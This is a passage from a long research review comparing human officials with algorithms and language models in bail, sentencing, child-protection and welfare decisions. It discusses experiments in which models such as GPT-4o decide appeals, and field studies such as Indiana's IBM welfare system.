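The fault didn't affect families at random, which limits what the comparison can prove. Replacing a number with zero changes a score only if the real number wasn't zero, so the families whose scores were too low may have had unusually long histories with the county. They could have been riskier than other families with the same correct score, and easier for a worker to recognise. Workers could also look up the correct records, so some of what they caught was X that the software had lost, not U, and an automatic check for suspicious zeros might have caught it too. But the county had no such check, so a fully automated hotline would have acted on the wrong scores.

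De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that many of the workers had learned to read the records before the software existed, so staff who have always had a score may catch less.

The study is also evidence against removing the software. According to Fogliato and colleagues, workers investigated 65% of the highest-risk reports before the county introduced the software and 77% afterwards, while investigating fewer of the rest. The share of investigated families whom the county accepted for services rose from 14% to 17%, which suggests that workers were choosing reports somewhat better. With the software, they investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports, the same 9-point gap as before. If they had investigated the same number of reports strictly by score, the gap would have been 15 points. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the decisions were correct,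 but workers using the software did better on several measures than either the workers or the software would have done alone.

### Mercy and proportionality as errors

The studies of bail, hospitals and child protection all measure decisions against one recorded outcome. Suppose a judge releases a mother with a 20% risk of missing court, because detaining her would put her children in care, and detains a man with no dependants and a 15% risk. By Angelova and colleagues' measure, the judge has ranked the two in the wrong order. The judge would also have broken the law in the city they studied, where bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. Their finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm therefore means that most did worse at the task the law had set them. Someone who agrees with Tasioulas that bail decisions should also take account of dependants could accept every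 number in the study and still think some of the overrides were right.

Hidden mercy is unlikely to explain the whole result, because it wouldn't make a judge stricter with one defendant after she heard about a violent crime by another. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results within groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge, so the judges weren't simply favouring one of those groups. But this doesn't rule out mercy for reasons that nobody recorded.

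Proportionality is harder to separate from error. The city's algorithm recommended detaining high-risk defendants even when the charge was minor. A judge might reasonably refuse to jail somebody for weeks over a petty theft, even if the defendant is likely to miss his court date. Kleinberg and colleagues found that New York's judges were most likely to release high-risk people when the current charge was minor, and treated this as a mistake in prediction. But a judge who cared about proportionality would also release them. The same judges were too harsh on low-risk people with serious charges, and proportionality is a weaker justification for that, because the court had not yet convicted those defendants.

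The problem is greater in sentencing, where the law allows judges to pursue several aims. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia who received an algorithm's advice on which offenders to keep out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, when judges departed from the advice, age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, and Black offenders received longer ones. Leniency towards someone with a steady job might be mercy, or a sensible wish not to make him unemployed, but extra severity towards Black offenders looks like discrimination. Reoffending rates show only who offended again, so they cannot be used to separate acceptable reasons for departing from the advice from unacceptable ones.

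The recorded outcome can be misleading. An arrest depends partly on where the police patrol, and acceptance for services in Allegheny County is another official's decision rather than a direct measure of harm to a child. Missed court dates are more reliable because the court itself records them. Averages that give every case the same weight can also hide a few overrides that prevented something terrible.

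## Experiments comparing judges with language models

Court records often show that a judge departed from a recommendation, but they rarely show why. Researchers who write the case themselves can find out more, because they know which facts matter legally and can change one fact while keeping the rest the same. A few teams have given such cases to sitting judges, and others have since given the same cases to large language models. Unlike a bail algorithm, these models can read the briefs, decide the appeal and write an opinion.

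### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the international war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case file portrayed the defendant sympathetically for some judges and unsympathetically for the others. The researchers also varied whether an earlier ruling, or precedent, supported the lower court's decision or counted against it. This gave four versions of the case, known as a 2 × 2 design.

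Four versions of the case, pairing each defendant with each precedent, let researchers separate the effect of the defendant from the effect of the precedent. If the only versions were a likeable defendant with a favourable precedent and an unlikeable one with an unfavourable precedent, a judge who cared only about the law and a judge who cared only about the defendant would both rule for the first man and against the second. With four versions, the two judges disagree about the likeable man with the unfavourable precedent and the unlikeable man with the favourable one. Each defendant also appears about equally often with each precedent, so the effect of the precedent roughly cancels out when researchers compare all the judges who read about one defendant with all those who read about the other.

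In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the lower court's decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but not what the defendant was like.

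With about 16 judges per defendant, a gap of 45 points means about seven judges decided differently. By a rough calculation, the true gap could plausibly be from 15 to 75 points. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of precedent, especially as Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent they used as weak. But when Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same appeal to 91 students at elite US law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, the students, unlike the judges, followed the weak precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

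In a larger experiment, *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) asked 299 judges from seven countries, including China, France and India, to decide a similar appeal. They again varied the precedent and the defendant, and added a suggested sentence that was short, medium or long. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which suggests that the judges' indifference to it in the earlier experiment was not due to the small sample.

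### GPT-4o decides the same appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the 31-judge experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not. Best of AI's *AI Judges Follow The Law, Human Judges Follow Their Hearts, Study Reveals* (2025) reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of decisions and the students in 85%, but it is an automated summary of a Forbes article and so only a third-hand source.

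Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. In one version they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by the language model Claude and lightly edited by Posner and Saran, suggests that this formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. An experiment on one model cannot establish that. GPT-4o was already an ordinary model by early 2025, and its behaviour could come from its training, or other instructions might have changed it.

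Later results partly support the second possibility. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less formalist, but they were still far more rigid than people.

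Katz and Zamir also found that the models' regard for justice depended on their instructions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules, whereas people gave some weight to both. In a benefits agency, this would give whoever writes the model's instructions a great deal of power. An official told to "apply the rules fairly" will work out some compromise in each case, while a model might resolve the ambiguity the same way for every claimant. Bovens and Zouridis made the same point about programmers who turned statutes into code, but changing one sentence of a prompt is much easier than rewriting a program.

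The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts an April 2026 lecture in which Posner suggested that the models are formalist because they learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. For example, a model trained on the written reasons of the 31 judges in the war-crimes experiment would have learned that precedent mattered and that the defendant's character never came up.

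### Choosing the law for a car accident

The follow-up experiment concerned how a court decides which state's law applies when a car crashes in one state and the victim sues in another. Some states use a rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened, which leaves the judge almost no discretion. Others use a standard, which gives the judge considerable discretion to weigh which state has the closest connection to the dispute.

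Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide such a case. Each judge imagined sitting in either Wyoming, which uses a rule, or South Dakota, which uses a standard, and had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The researchers also varied which state's law was legally correct and which side the judges were likely to sympathize with, for a total of eight versions. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges or that the rule constrained them more than the standard, and no evidence that sympathy influenced them.

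In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in 2025, chose the legally correct state every time under both the rule and the standard, although some of the other models did not. Secondary reports put the judges' success rate at 52%. This is close to the 50% expected by chance, which fits Klerman and Spamann's finding that the law had little influence. With 61 judges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 65%.

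The comparison depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran follow Klerman and Spamann in counting any departure from the law, but they concede that under a standard, a judge who departs from the most obvious reading may be using the discretion that the standard gives her. In the versions that use a standard, a perfect score therefore means only that the model agreed with the researchers about how to weigh the connections. This defence of the judges is much weaker in Wyoming, where the rule says that the place of the accident decides which law applies. If the accident happened in Kansas, there is nothing to weigh, yet judges still made errors under this rule.

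The artificial conditions probably caused some of those errors. Judges normally have clerks to research technical questions, and a judge who hasn't dealt with choice of law for twenty years may do badly working alone for 50 minutes. To learn what to expect from its own judges, a court would need to test them with their clerks, on questions they actually get. The models may also have had an advantage, because the original study was several years old and could have been in their training data. Still, it would be surprising if these problems explained a gap between 52% and 100%.

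In the car-accident case, the judges seem to have followed neither the law nor their sympathies very closely. The absence of a sympathy effect does not fit well with the popular summary that judges, unlike machines, decide by sympathy rather than law.

### Other influences on models

A model that ignores a likeable war-crimes defendant may still respond to other legally irrelevant factors. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models act as jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a practising lawyer reviewed. Each simulated juror decided with and without a statement in which the defendant asked for sympathy, justified his actions or expressed remorse. Wu scored the verdicts from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crimes).

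Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. In 15 of the 20 models, the statement made the average verdict harsher. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, became harsher in 14% of cases and more lenient in 8%, while Gemini 3 Flash became harsher in 5% and more lenient in 15%. No model's average verdict changed by more than about 0.6 points out of 15. For several models, including GPT-5.4, harsher and more lenient changes almost balanced, which is roughly what random variation between runs would produce.

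In some cases, the simulated jurors punished emotional appeals. One of them, for example, thought a charismatic speech could not outweigh the defendant's own admission. But when Wu compared statements with each other, the more emotional ones went with milder verdicts in a modest majority of models. The harsher average may therefore have more to do with what defendants disclosed than with their emotional appeals. A man who says he is sorry for the stabbing has also admitted it, and a juror may properly take that into account. The war-crimes experiment avoided this problem by making its sympathetic details legally irrelevant.

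In Wu's clearest result, the simulated jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose backgrounds suited their own politics, and this had a larger effect than either emotion or remorse. However, Wu had given each juror a profile, such as a liberal law-firm assistant in Chicago, so the result shows that models can imitate a partisan juror, not that they are partisan without being prompted. It also suggests that formalism is not a fixed property of language models, since the role an operator assigns can evidently make their decisions depend on things unrelated to the law.

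*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025 without assigning them a personality. The models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad. People in an earlier study showed the same bias, by 0.5 points. In a discrimination case, the models made a prestigious company pay roughly one and a half to three times as much as an ordinary one for the same conduct, compared with about three times for people. Liu ran each prompt only ten times and took the human figures from other studies, so the comparisons are rough.

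The variation between runs is perhaps more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Katz and Zamir, by contrast, found far less noise in models than in people, and they also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is probably because their models were given a rule or a clear instruction to apply, while Liu's were given little guidance on how to set an amount. If so, an agency can expect a model to be consistent in deciding whether a form arrived on time, but shouldn't assume the same when the question is how much compensation a claimant deserves.

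### Bias or equity

The judges in the war-crimes experiment let legally irrelevant facts affect their decisions, which Spamann and Klöhn call bias. Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, note that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about litigants, and that politicians and the public expect them to do so. On this reading, GPT-4o did what the judges had sworn to do, and replacing the judges with it would remove a fault.

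In a passage of *Judge AI* that Norton and Rapoport quote in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from rules that would produce bad moral, social or policy outcomes. They add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students make better judges than professionals do.

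The argument about students is weak, because judges could be better than students at assessing witnesses or running a trial and still have become careless about precedent. Similarly, experienced drivers are better than learners overall but may check their mirrors less often, and nobody would call that part of their skill.

The appeal to bad outcomes is more serious, but the war-crimes case is a poor example of it. A defendant's likeability has no obvious bearing on whether he is guilty of a war crime, though it might bear on his sentence. Aristotle's equity corrects a law in cases the legislator failed to foresee, but anyone drafting a law on war crimes could foresee that some defendants would be likeable.

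The judges' silence about the defendant also counts against them. A judge who believed that justice required an exception could have said so, and a higher court could then have considered her reasons. Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, describes a more open way to deal with a bad rule. She says she will "hold my nose" and follow the law, but may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She adds that bankruptcy judges have some limited power to do equity, so some departures from the usual rule are lawful. The judges in the experiment might have described their own habits in much the same way.

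Posner objects to AI judges partly because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. This is a fair worry, but the original experiment with human judges, which he repeated with GPT-4o, gives grounds for the same worry about judges.

For benefit claims, much depends on how the legislature wrote the rule. In the hospital example, the law lets the caseworker extend the deadline for a "good reason", so the woman's sepsis is legally relevant and even a strict formalist should extend it. A formalist model would wrongly suspend her payments mainly if it had no record of the sepsis. If the legislature removed the "good reason" wording, the model would suspend her payments even if it had that record, while a sympathetic official might bend the rule. The war-crimes experiment suggests that some officials would bend it for her, but also that they might help a likeable claimant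 and not an equally ill one who had been rude on the phone.

### Separating the two readings

Researchers could distinguish bias from equity by finding out which facts cause judges to depart from the law, and whether people think those facts should count. The defendants in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment differed in several characteristics at once, so we can't tell which characteristics influenced the judges. A larger experiment could vary such characteristics separately, such as whether the defendant acted under threat, has young children, has an accent or comes from an unpopular country.

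Other people, who hadn't seen the results, would then say which of these facts ought to matter. They would need to hear arguments on both sides and apply their answer consistently. Someone who thinks defendants with young children should get leniency doesn't really endorse that principle if she withdraws it for a fraudster she dislikes. It would look like equity if judges departed from the law mostly because of threats and dependants, but it would be bias if they did so mostly because of accents and nationality.

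It also matters whether judges depart from the law in the same cases. Suppose 20 judges each decide the same ten cases, all of which have a clear legal answer, and depart from that answer 20% of the time. If all 20 depart in the same two cases, something about those cases is leading them to do so. If the departures are scattered at random, about four judges depart in each case, and a defendant's result depends on which judge he gets. Researchers can measure the difference by calculating the chance that two randomly chosen judges both depart in a randomly chosen case, which is 20% in the first situation but only about 4% in the second.

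Agreement among the judges wouldn't prove equity, because they could share a prejudice. If all 20 departed in the two cases with a foreign defendant, they would be consistent but wrong. Scattered departures wouldn't prove bias either. The judges might depart only for reasons that people endorse, but notice those reasons in some cases and miss them in others, like the caseworkers who found some of the claimants in hospital and suspended the rest. The judges would then be exercising real equity, but unreliably, and a checklist or a second reader might improve their decisions more than a machine would.

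The existing experiments cannot settle this, because each judge in the studies by Spamann and Klöhn and by Klerman and Spamann decided only one version of one case. The 45-point gap suggests that many judges in the war-crimes appeal leaned the same way, so those departures weren't purely random. In the car-accident case, neither the law nor sympathy explains much of the judges' decisions, which look more like noise or may reflect reasons the researchers didn't vary. Katz and Zamir's results fall in between, because people took justice into account but also varied much more than the models.

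Researchers need only the first of these tests for a model that applies the law the same way every time. Such a model will deny exceptions in the same cases whichever court or office uses it, so researchers can collect those cases and ask people whether an exception should have been made.

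## Field studies of services that removed, restricted or assisted their officials

Experiments with invented cases can show how judges and models decide, but not what happens to people afterwards. To study that, researchers need a real service that changed for some people and not for others. Some governments have removed officials from a service, limited what they could do, or given them a new tool. A few of these changes allow a fair comparison.

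### Indiana's caseworkers

Until 2007, a poor family in Indiana that needed help dealt with a caseworker at its county welfare office. The caseworker had a list of families, met them face to face and guided them through the forms. Governor Mitch Daniels called the system wasteful and full of fraud, and in December 2006 the state awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise it. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) point out that Indiana's error rates in food assistance were then slightly above the national average but below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan.

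Under the new system, people applied online or by phone and sent in documents for scanning. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, where they worked through tasks from a computerised queue, so a claimant who rang twice spoke to two different people. The state still made the final decision on eligibility, so the decision was not strictly automated. IBM mostly replaced the help caseworkers gave around the decision, which makes Indiana a good test of the argument from care.

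Call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. The number of unprocessed or lost documents rose from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. A single missing document could be enough for an application to be refused. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the letters that followed didn't explain the mistake.

One claimant's experience closely resembles the hospital example. According to the state's later lawsuit against IBM, she missed the interview to renew her health cover because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She rang the call centre to explain, but still lost her health cover and then her food assistance. A lawsuit is a one-sided source, but if this account is accurate, the agency's contractor knew why she had missed the interview and cut her off anyway. The operator may have had no power to help. The Nation's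 *Want to Cut Welfare?*, a critical account of the scheme, reports that eligibility workers no longer had the authority to act independently to help clients get verified.

### What the staged introduction makes possible

Indiana introduced the system in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, in 27 more in March 2008 and in another 20 that May. It halted the expansion in January 2009 because of poor performance, and ended the contract in December. By then 59 of the 92 counties, with 48% of the state's caseload, had switched.

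Wu and Meyer compared the change in enrolment in the counties that switched with the change in the others, a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing enrolment levels directly would be misleading because the counties that switched were poorer and more rural. A simple before-and-after comparison would also mislead, because the Great Recession was pushing more people onto benefits throughout the period.

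Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county has 10,000 people on food assistance before it switches and 9,350 a year later. Its enrolment has fallen by 6.5%, while enrolment in similar counties that kept their caseworkers has risen by 10%. Without the switch, the first county would probably have had 11,000 recipients, so the estimated loss is 1,650 people, or 15% of that number.

The calculation assumes that enrolment in both groups would have followed the same trend if nobody had switched. No one can observe that directly, but food assistance enrolment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years, through several recessions and booms. Unemployment in the two groups also followed similar paths after the switch. Leaving out the 26 counties that were severely flooded in 2008 made little difference, and adding counties just across the state border to the comparison group produced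 very similar results for food assistance.

The staged start dates provide another check. A change in federal rules, for example, would have affected every county on the same date, but enrolment in each group of counties departed from the trend only after that group switched. Most of the statistical weight still comes from the counties that never switched, because the three start dates were only seven months apart.

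### Who lost benefits

Wu and Meyer had records of nearly 3 million recipients of food assistance, cash assistance for families with children, or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Enrolment fell in all three programmes, but by very different amounts.

| Programme | How often recipients renew | Fall in enrolment after one year | Rise in the share leaving each month | Remaining gap six years after the switch |
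|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food assistance | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 0.74 percentage points | 3%, within the margin of error |
| Cash assistance | Every 6 months | 24% | 1.05 percentage points | None |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% | 0.04 points, within the margin of error | 2% |

The effect on Medicaid is the least certain. When Wu and Meyer allowed for local shocks shared by counties in the same region, the short-run effects on food and cash assistance remained statistically significant at a lenient threshold, but the effect on Medicaid did not.

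Most people on cash assistance also received food assistance and Medicaid, so Wu and Meyer could follow the same people in all three programmes. Over three years, this group's enrolment in cash assistance fell by 11.5% and in food assistance by 4.2%, while its Medicaid enrolment hardly changed. People on cash assistance tend to be worse off than people on Medicaid, but that can't explain why the same people left one programme more than another. They dealt with the same call centres for all three benefits, and were most likely to lose cash assistance, which they had to renew most often and which required them to report every change in income.

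The system had opposite effects on new applicants and existing recipients. People who started receiving food assistance after the switch had incomes 8.9% lower than expected from the comparison counties and were 6.7% more likely to be disabled, so those who failed to get in, or never applied, were mostly people in less need. But people who left food assistance also had incomes 7.9% lower than expected and were 5.1% more likely to be disabled, which means the system disproportionately removed people in greater need at renewal. The pattern was similar but less clear for the other two programmes.

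Wu and Meyer suggest that paperwork loses both the least needy and the most needy, but at different stages. Someone with a fairly good income may decide that food assistance isn't worth an hour on hold, and never apply. Few such people are left by renewal, so those who fail it tend to be people who can't manage the forms. Ranchordás's argument about honest mistakes predicts this second kind of loss. An agency that looked only at its average recipient would miss it, because the two effects partly cancel out and recipients as a whole became slightly poorer, which looks like good targeting.

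Some of the people who lost benefits were probably not entitled to them. Overpayments of food assistance fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, which was one of the state's aims. The fall in enrolment therefore isn't a count of wrongful refusals. But better fraud detection is unlikely to explain why the people leaving were poorer and more often disabled than before.

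The state replaced IBM's system with a hybrid that restored local offices and face-to-face help. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment was still about 2% lower in the counties that had switched to IBM's system. The gap in cash assistance had closed, probably because few people stay on it for long, so most later recipients had never dealt with IBM. A temporary failure can apparently have lasting effects on a programme whose members normally stay for years.

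Wu and Meyer also looked at programmes that IBM did not run, where they expected no change. They found almost none in Social Security or Medicare, the main programmes for retired people. But enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for elderly and disabled people with little money, fell by 2% to 3%. Wu and Meyer suggest that claimants may no longer have been hearing about other programmes from their caseworkers. Losing such unrecorded help would fit the argument from care, but this is only weak evidence for it, because the counties could also have differed in some way the researchers missed.

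### Three changes at once

Indiana's claimants lost a caseworker who knew them, faced stricter treatment of mistakes, and had to use phone lines that were often overloaded. Wu and Meyer attribute the losses to all three changes, but their method cannot separate the changes' effects because every county that switched got all three at once.

Some details suggest that paperwork was the problem. Over three years, enrolment in cash assistance fell by about 21% in cases that included an adult, compared with 15% in cases where only the children received it. Adults had work requirements and therefore more income to prove. However, helping people prove their income was a large part of the caseworkers' job, so the difference doesn't show whether the stricter rules or the loss of help caused the decline. Most people might have stayed enrolled with either a patient caseworker to help them meet the strict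 rules or more lenient rules that they could meet without help.

Fred Gilbert, a retired caseworker who worked with refugee families in Fort Wayne for more than 30 years, told The Nation that staff had become "slaves to the task system", and that a caseworker's job was to help people "wade through the mess". The same article reports that until the 1960s, white caseworkers in the United States used vague rules about "suitable homes" to exclude Black families from welfare. Assigning each task to whichever official is free makes it harder for one official to look after a family, but also harder for one official to keep a family off benefits for years.

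None of the systems in these field studies was modern AI. IBM's consisted largely of web forms, scanners and a queue. The studies show what happened when agencies removed or restricted officials, but not what would happen if a capable model answered the phone at once, recognised that the claimant was in hospital and had the power to extend her deadline.

### Closing offices without new software

The US Social Security Administration has also taken away in-person help, but without introducing a new computer system. It has closed some of the field offices that help people apply for disability benefits. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) used these closures to study what happens when that help becomes harder to reach. They present evidence that the timing of the closures was effectively random, so areas that lost an office early can be compared with those that lost one later.

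After a closure, applications from the surrounding area fell by 10%, but the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. In a typical zip code, that meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards every quarter. These figures imply that about half of all applications succeeded before the closures, whereas the lost awards equalled nearly four-fifths of the lost applications. So the people who gave up were apparently much more likely than the average applicant to have qualified.

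Part of the gap may instead be due to people who still applied, but without help, and failed because their applications were worse. Either way, people who would have received a disability benefit with an office nearby did not get one. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Someone with a very severe condition may qualify on medical records alone, while a borderline case depends more on how well the form describes it.

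Deshpande and Li also tried to find out why the closures mattered. Congestion at neighbouring offices seems to have been more important than longer journeys or lack of information. This makes it more plausible that overloaded phone lines account for a good part of Indiana's losses, and that an agency that keeps its officials could cause similar harm by having too few of them. It also counts against blaming software as such, since the closures give no reason to expect a 16% fall in awards if a ministry automates its renewals and keeps its counters well staffed.

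### Fingerprints for food rations

India's largest social protection programme supplies subsidised food through local ration shops. The dealer who runs a shop decides in practice who gets their grain, though he is not quite an official. If he knows a family, he can let a neighbour collect its ration when the grandmother is ill. He can also falsely record that the family collected its grain, then sell the grain himself.

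To stop the second practice, the state of Jharkhand began requiring a biometric check, normally a fingerprint scan. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change partly through a large randomised experiment. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

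An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, separates two steps. The first was the fingerprint requirement, which the researchers randomised across areas. By itself it did not reduce theft, and it cut the benefits of people who had not yet registered an ID by about 10%. In the second step, the government used the new transaction records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Theft then fell considerably, but genuine beneficiaries also received less food. This step was not randomised, so the evidence on it is weaker.

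The reform restricted the dealer's discretion, which stopped his theft but also removed some of his flexibility. Whether that was a net gain depends on how much worse it is for a hungry family to lose a month's grain than for the state to lose the same grain to a thief. It also depends on whether the family's loss was avoidable. For example, a shop could be allowed to serve a known family when scanning fails, with a check afterwards, but this would restore some opportunity to steal along with some discretion.

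### Inspectors who choose where to go

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the value of discretion more directly in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They worked with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose which factories to inspect. For a randomly selected group of factories, the regulator doubled the inspection rate but had to assign the extra visits at random.

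Doubling the number of inspections made factories comply with the rules only slightly more often, which suggests that inspections do not work mainly through the threat of a visit. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator chose. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it suspected of being the dirtiest up to ten times. The researchers estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have.

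That last figure comes from a mathematical model fitted to the experiment, because no group of factories received extra visits chosen by the regulator. But the inspectors clearly knew something useful, whereas most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did no better than chance when they overrode the algorithm. One likely reason for the difference is that inspectors who return to a factory with measuring equipment find out whether their last suspicion was right, while bail judges have a written report and a few minutes to decide.

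Random selection is easy to beat, however. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied the US workplace-safety regulator, which had chosen some of its inspections at random. They estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. So inspectors in one country and software in another can do better than random selection, but neither study compares inspectors with software.

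Discretion also works only if officials want to use it well. In an earlier experiment in Gujarat, the same four economists found that private auditors routinely reported falsely low pollution readings when the factories they audited chose and paid them. The auditors reported more truthfully after the researchers changed who paid them and had some of their readings checked.

### A risk score for child-protection teams

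In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have the capacity to investigate about 30%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month randomised trial of a risk score for these teams, calculated mainly from the family's past records and similar to the one in Allegheny County. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams could see the score for some households but not for others, and they were free to ignore it.

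The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which are a better measure of harm than the agency's own decisions. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in households where the team could see the score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, or about 3 fewer for every 100 children. The number of investigations did not rise.

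These results are encouraging but not secure. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time for the index (p = 0.046) and about 7% of the time for injuries. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. All six declined, though none of the individual declines was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers detected no effect on how often people reported the children again. Reassuringly, when a team should have seen the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable, the children fared about as well as those in the control group.

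The teams were about as likely to investigate a child with a high score as one with a low score, whether or not they could see the score. But when they had seen it, the children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits, and investigators more often found injuries on the children they did visit. The teams seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's past, and then thought harder about the present. Their notes mentioned siblings and custody somewhat more often, along with words such as "new" and "prior". The change was small, since a program could predict from the notes only slightly better than chance whether a team had seen the score.

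Almost all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those with question marks or words like "unclear" in the notes. This fits the idea that people's judgement is most useful in unusual cases, and suggests that a tool can help by leaving people more attention for those cases.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the score would have done better on its own. No group of children had their cases decided that way, partly because the law requires an investigation after some allegations whatever the family's history. So the researchers worked out what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores:

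1. They took the children whose teams had not seen the score, and compared each team's decision with the one the score implied.
2. Where the two agreed, the child's real outcome could stand.
3. Where the team had investigated but the score would not have, they assumed that the child would have been just as safe without an investigation. This favours the score.
4. Where the team had not investigated but the score would have, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

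With realistic assumptions in the last step, children did slightly better under teams that could see the score than they would have under the score alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills say in their summary that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. On harm to children, their figures support a weaker claim, that the teams did at least about as well as a generous estimate of what the score could do.

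The case for the teams is stronger on fairness. The score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did, with no sign that this would have protected the children better. The teams were also biased. Without the score, they investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children. This gap largely disappeared when they could see the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, too few for a precise estimate.

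The workers had an advantage partly because the score did not use the new allegation. The text of incoming reports never reached the servers that calculated it. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, and any competent person would overrule it. The county had kept the tool narrow, partly to remind workers that their own diligence mattered. The trial therefore shows that people can add a lot to a tool that lacks the most important fact in the case, but it cannot show how much they would add to a tool that had that fact.

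### Where the saved time goes

In the older welfare systems, much of the saving from automation did not go towards giving staff more time for the public, the benefit that Coglianese and several governments hope for. The Nation reports that Florida, which replaced eligibility interviews with online questionnaires in 2004, cut its welfare staff by 40%. The state relied on more than 3,000 community organisations, which received little or no funding or training, to give applicants access to computers.

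Indiana relied on similar partners. The director of the public library in Muncie described lines of desperate people waiting for help with their applications. When applicants couldn't use a computer, library workers and volunteers had to read the questions aloud, including questions about mental health, and type in the answers. The state's welfare offices no longer did this work, so counting only the agency's own hours would make this look like time saved.

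The Colorado tool did not measurably shorten the teams' discussions, but it changed what they paid attention to. Maria Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) evaluated a similar tool in another child-protection agency and, according to Grimon and Mills, found slightly shorter discussions, though this doesn't show that workers spent the saved time with families.

Supporters of AI note-taking now make the same promise to social workers. Councils in England have adopted tools that record a conversation with a client and draft the notes and assessments. Evaluations have tended to report time saved on paperwork, often as estimated by the social workers themselves. Saving time is valuable if it reduces exhaustion in a job that many people leave. But social workers could use the time for longer visits, extra cases or evenings at home, and an estimate of the hours saved does not show which. If a council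 responds by giving each social worker more families, each family could get less time than before.

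## Inquiries and court cases on automated systems that harmed people

Wu and Meyer could estimate Indiana's losses because some counties kept their caseworkers. Many governments introduce a new system everywhere at once, which leaves no comparison group. But when a system goes badly wrong, a commission or court may investigate, and investigators can read internal emails and question ministers. Four such cases come up often in arguments about automation: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, Michigan's unemployment-fraud system and South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant.

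### Robodebt in Australia

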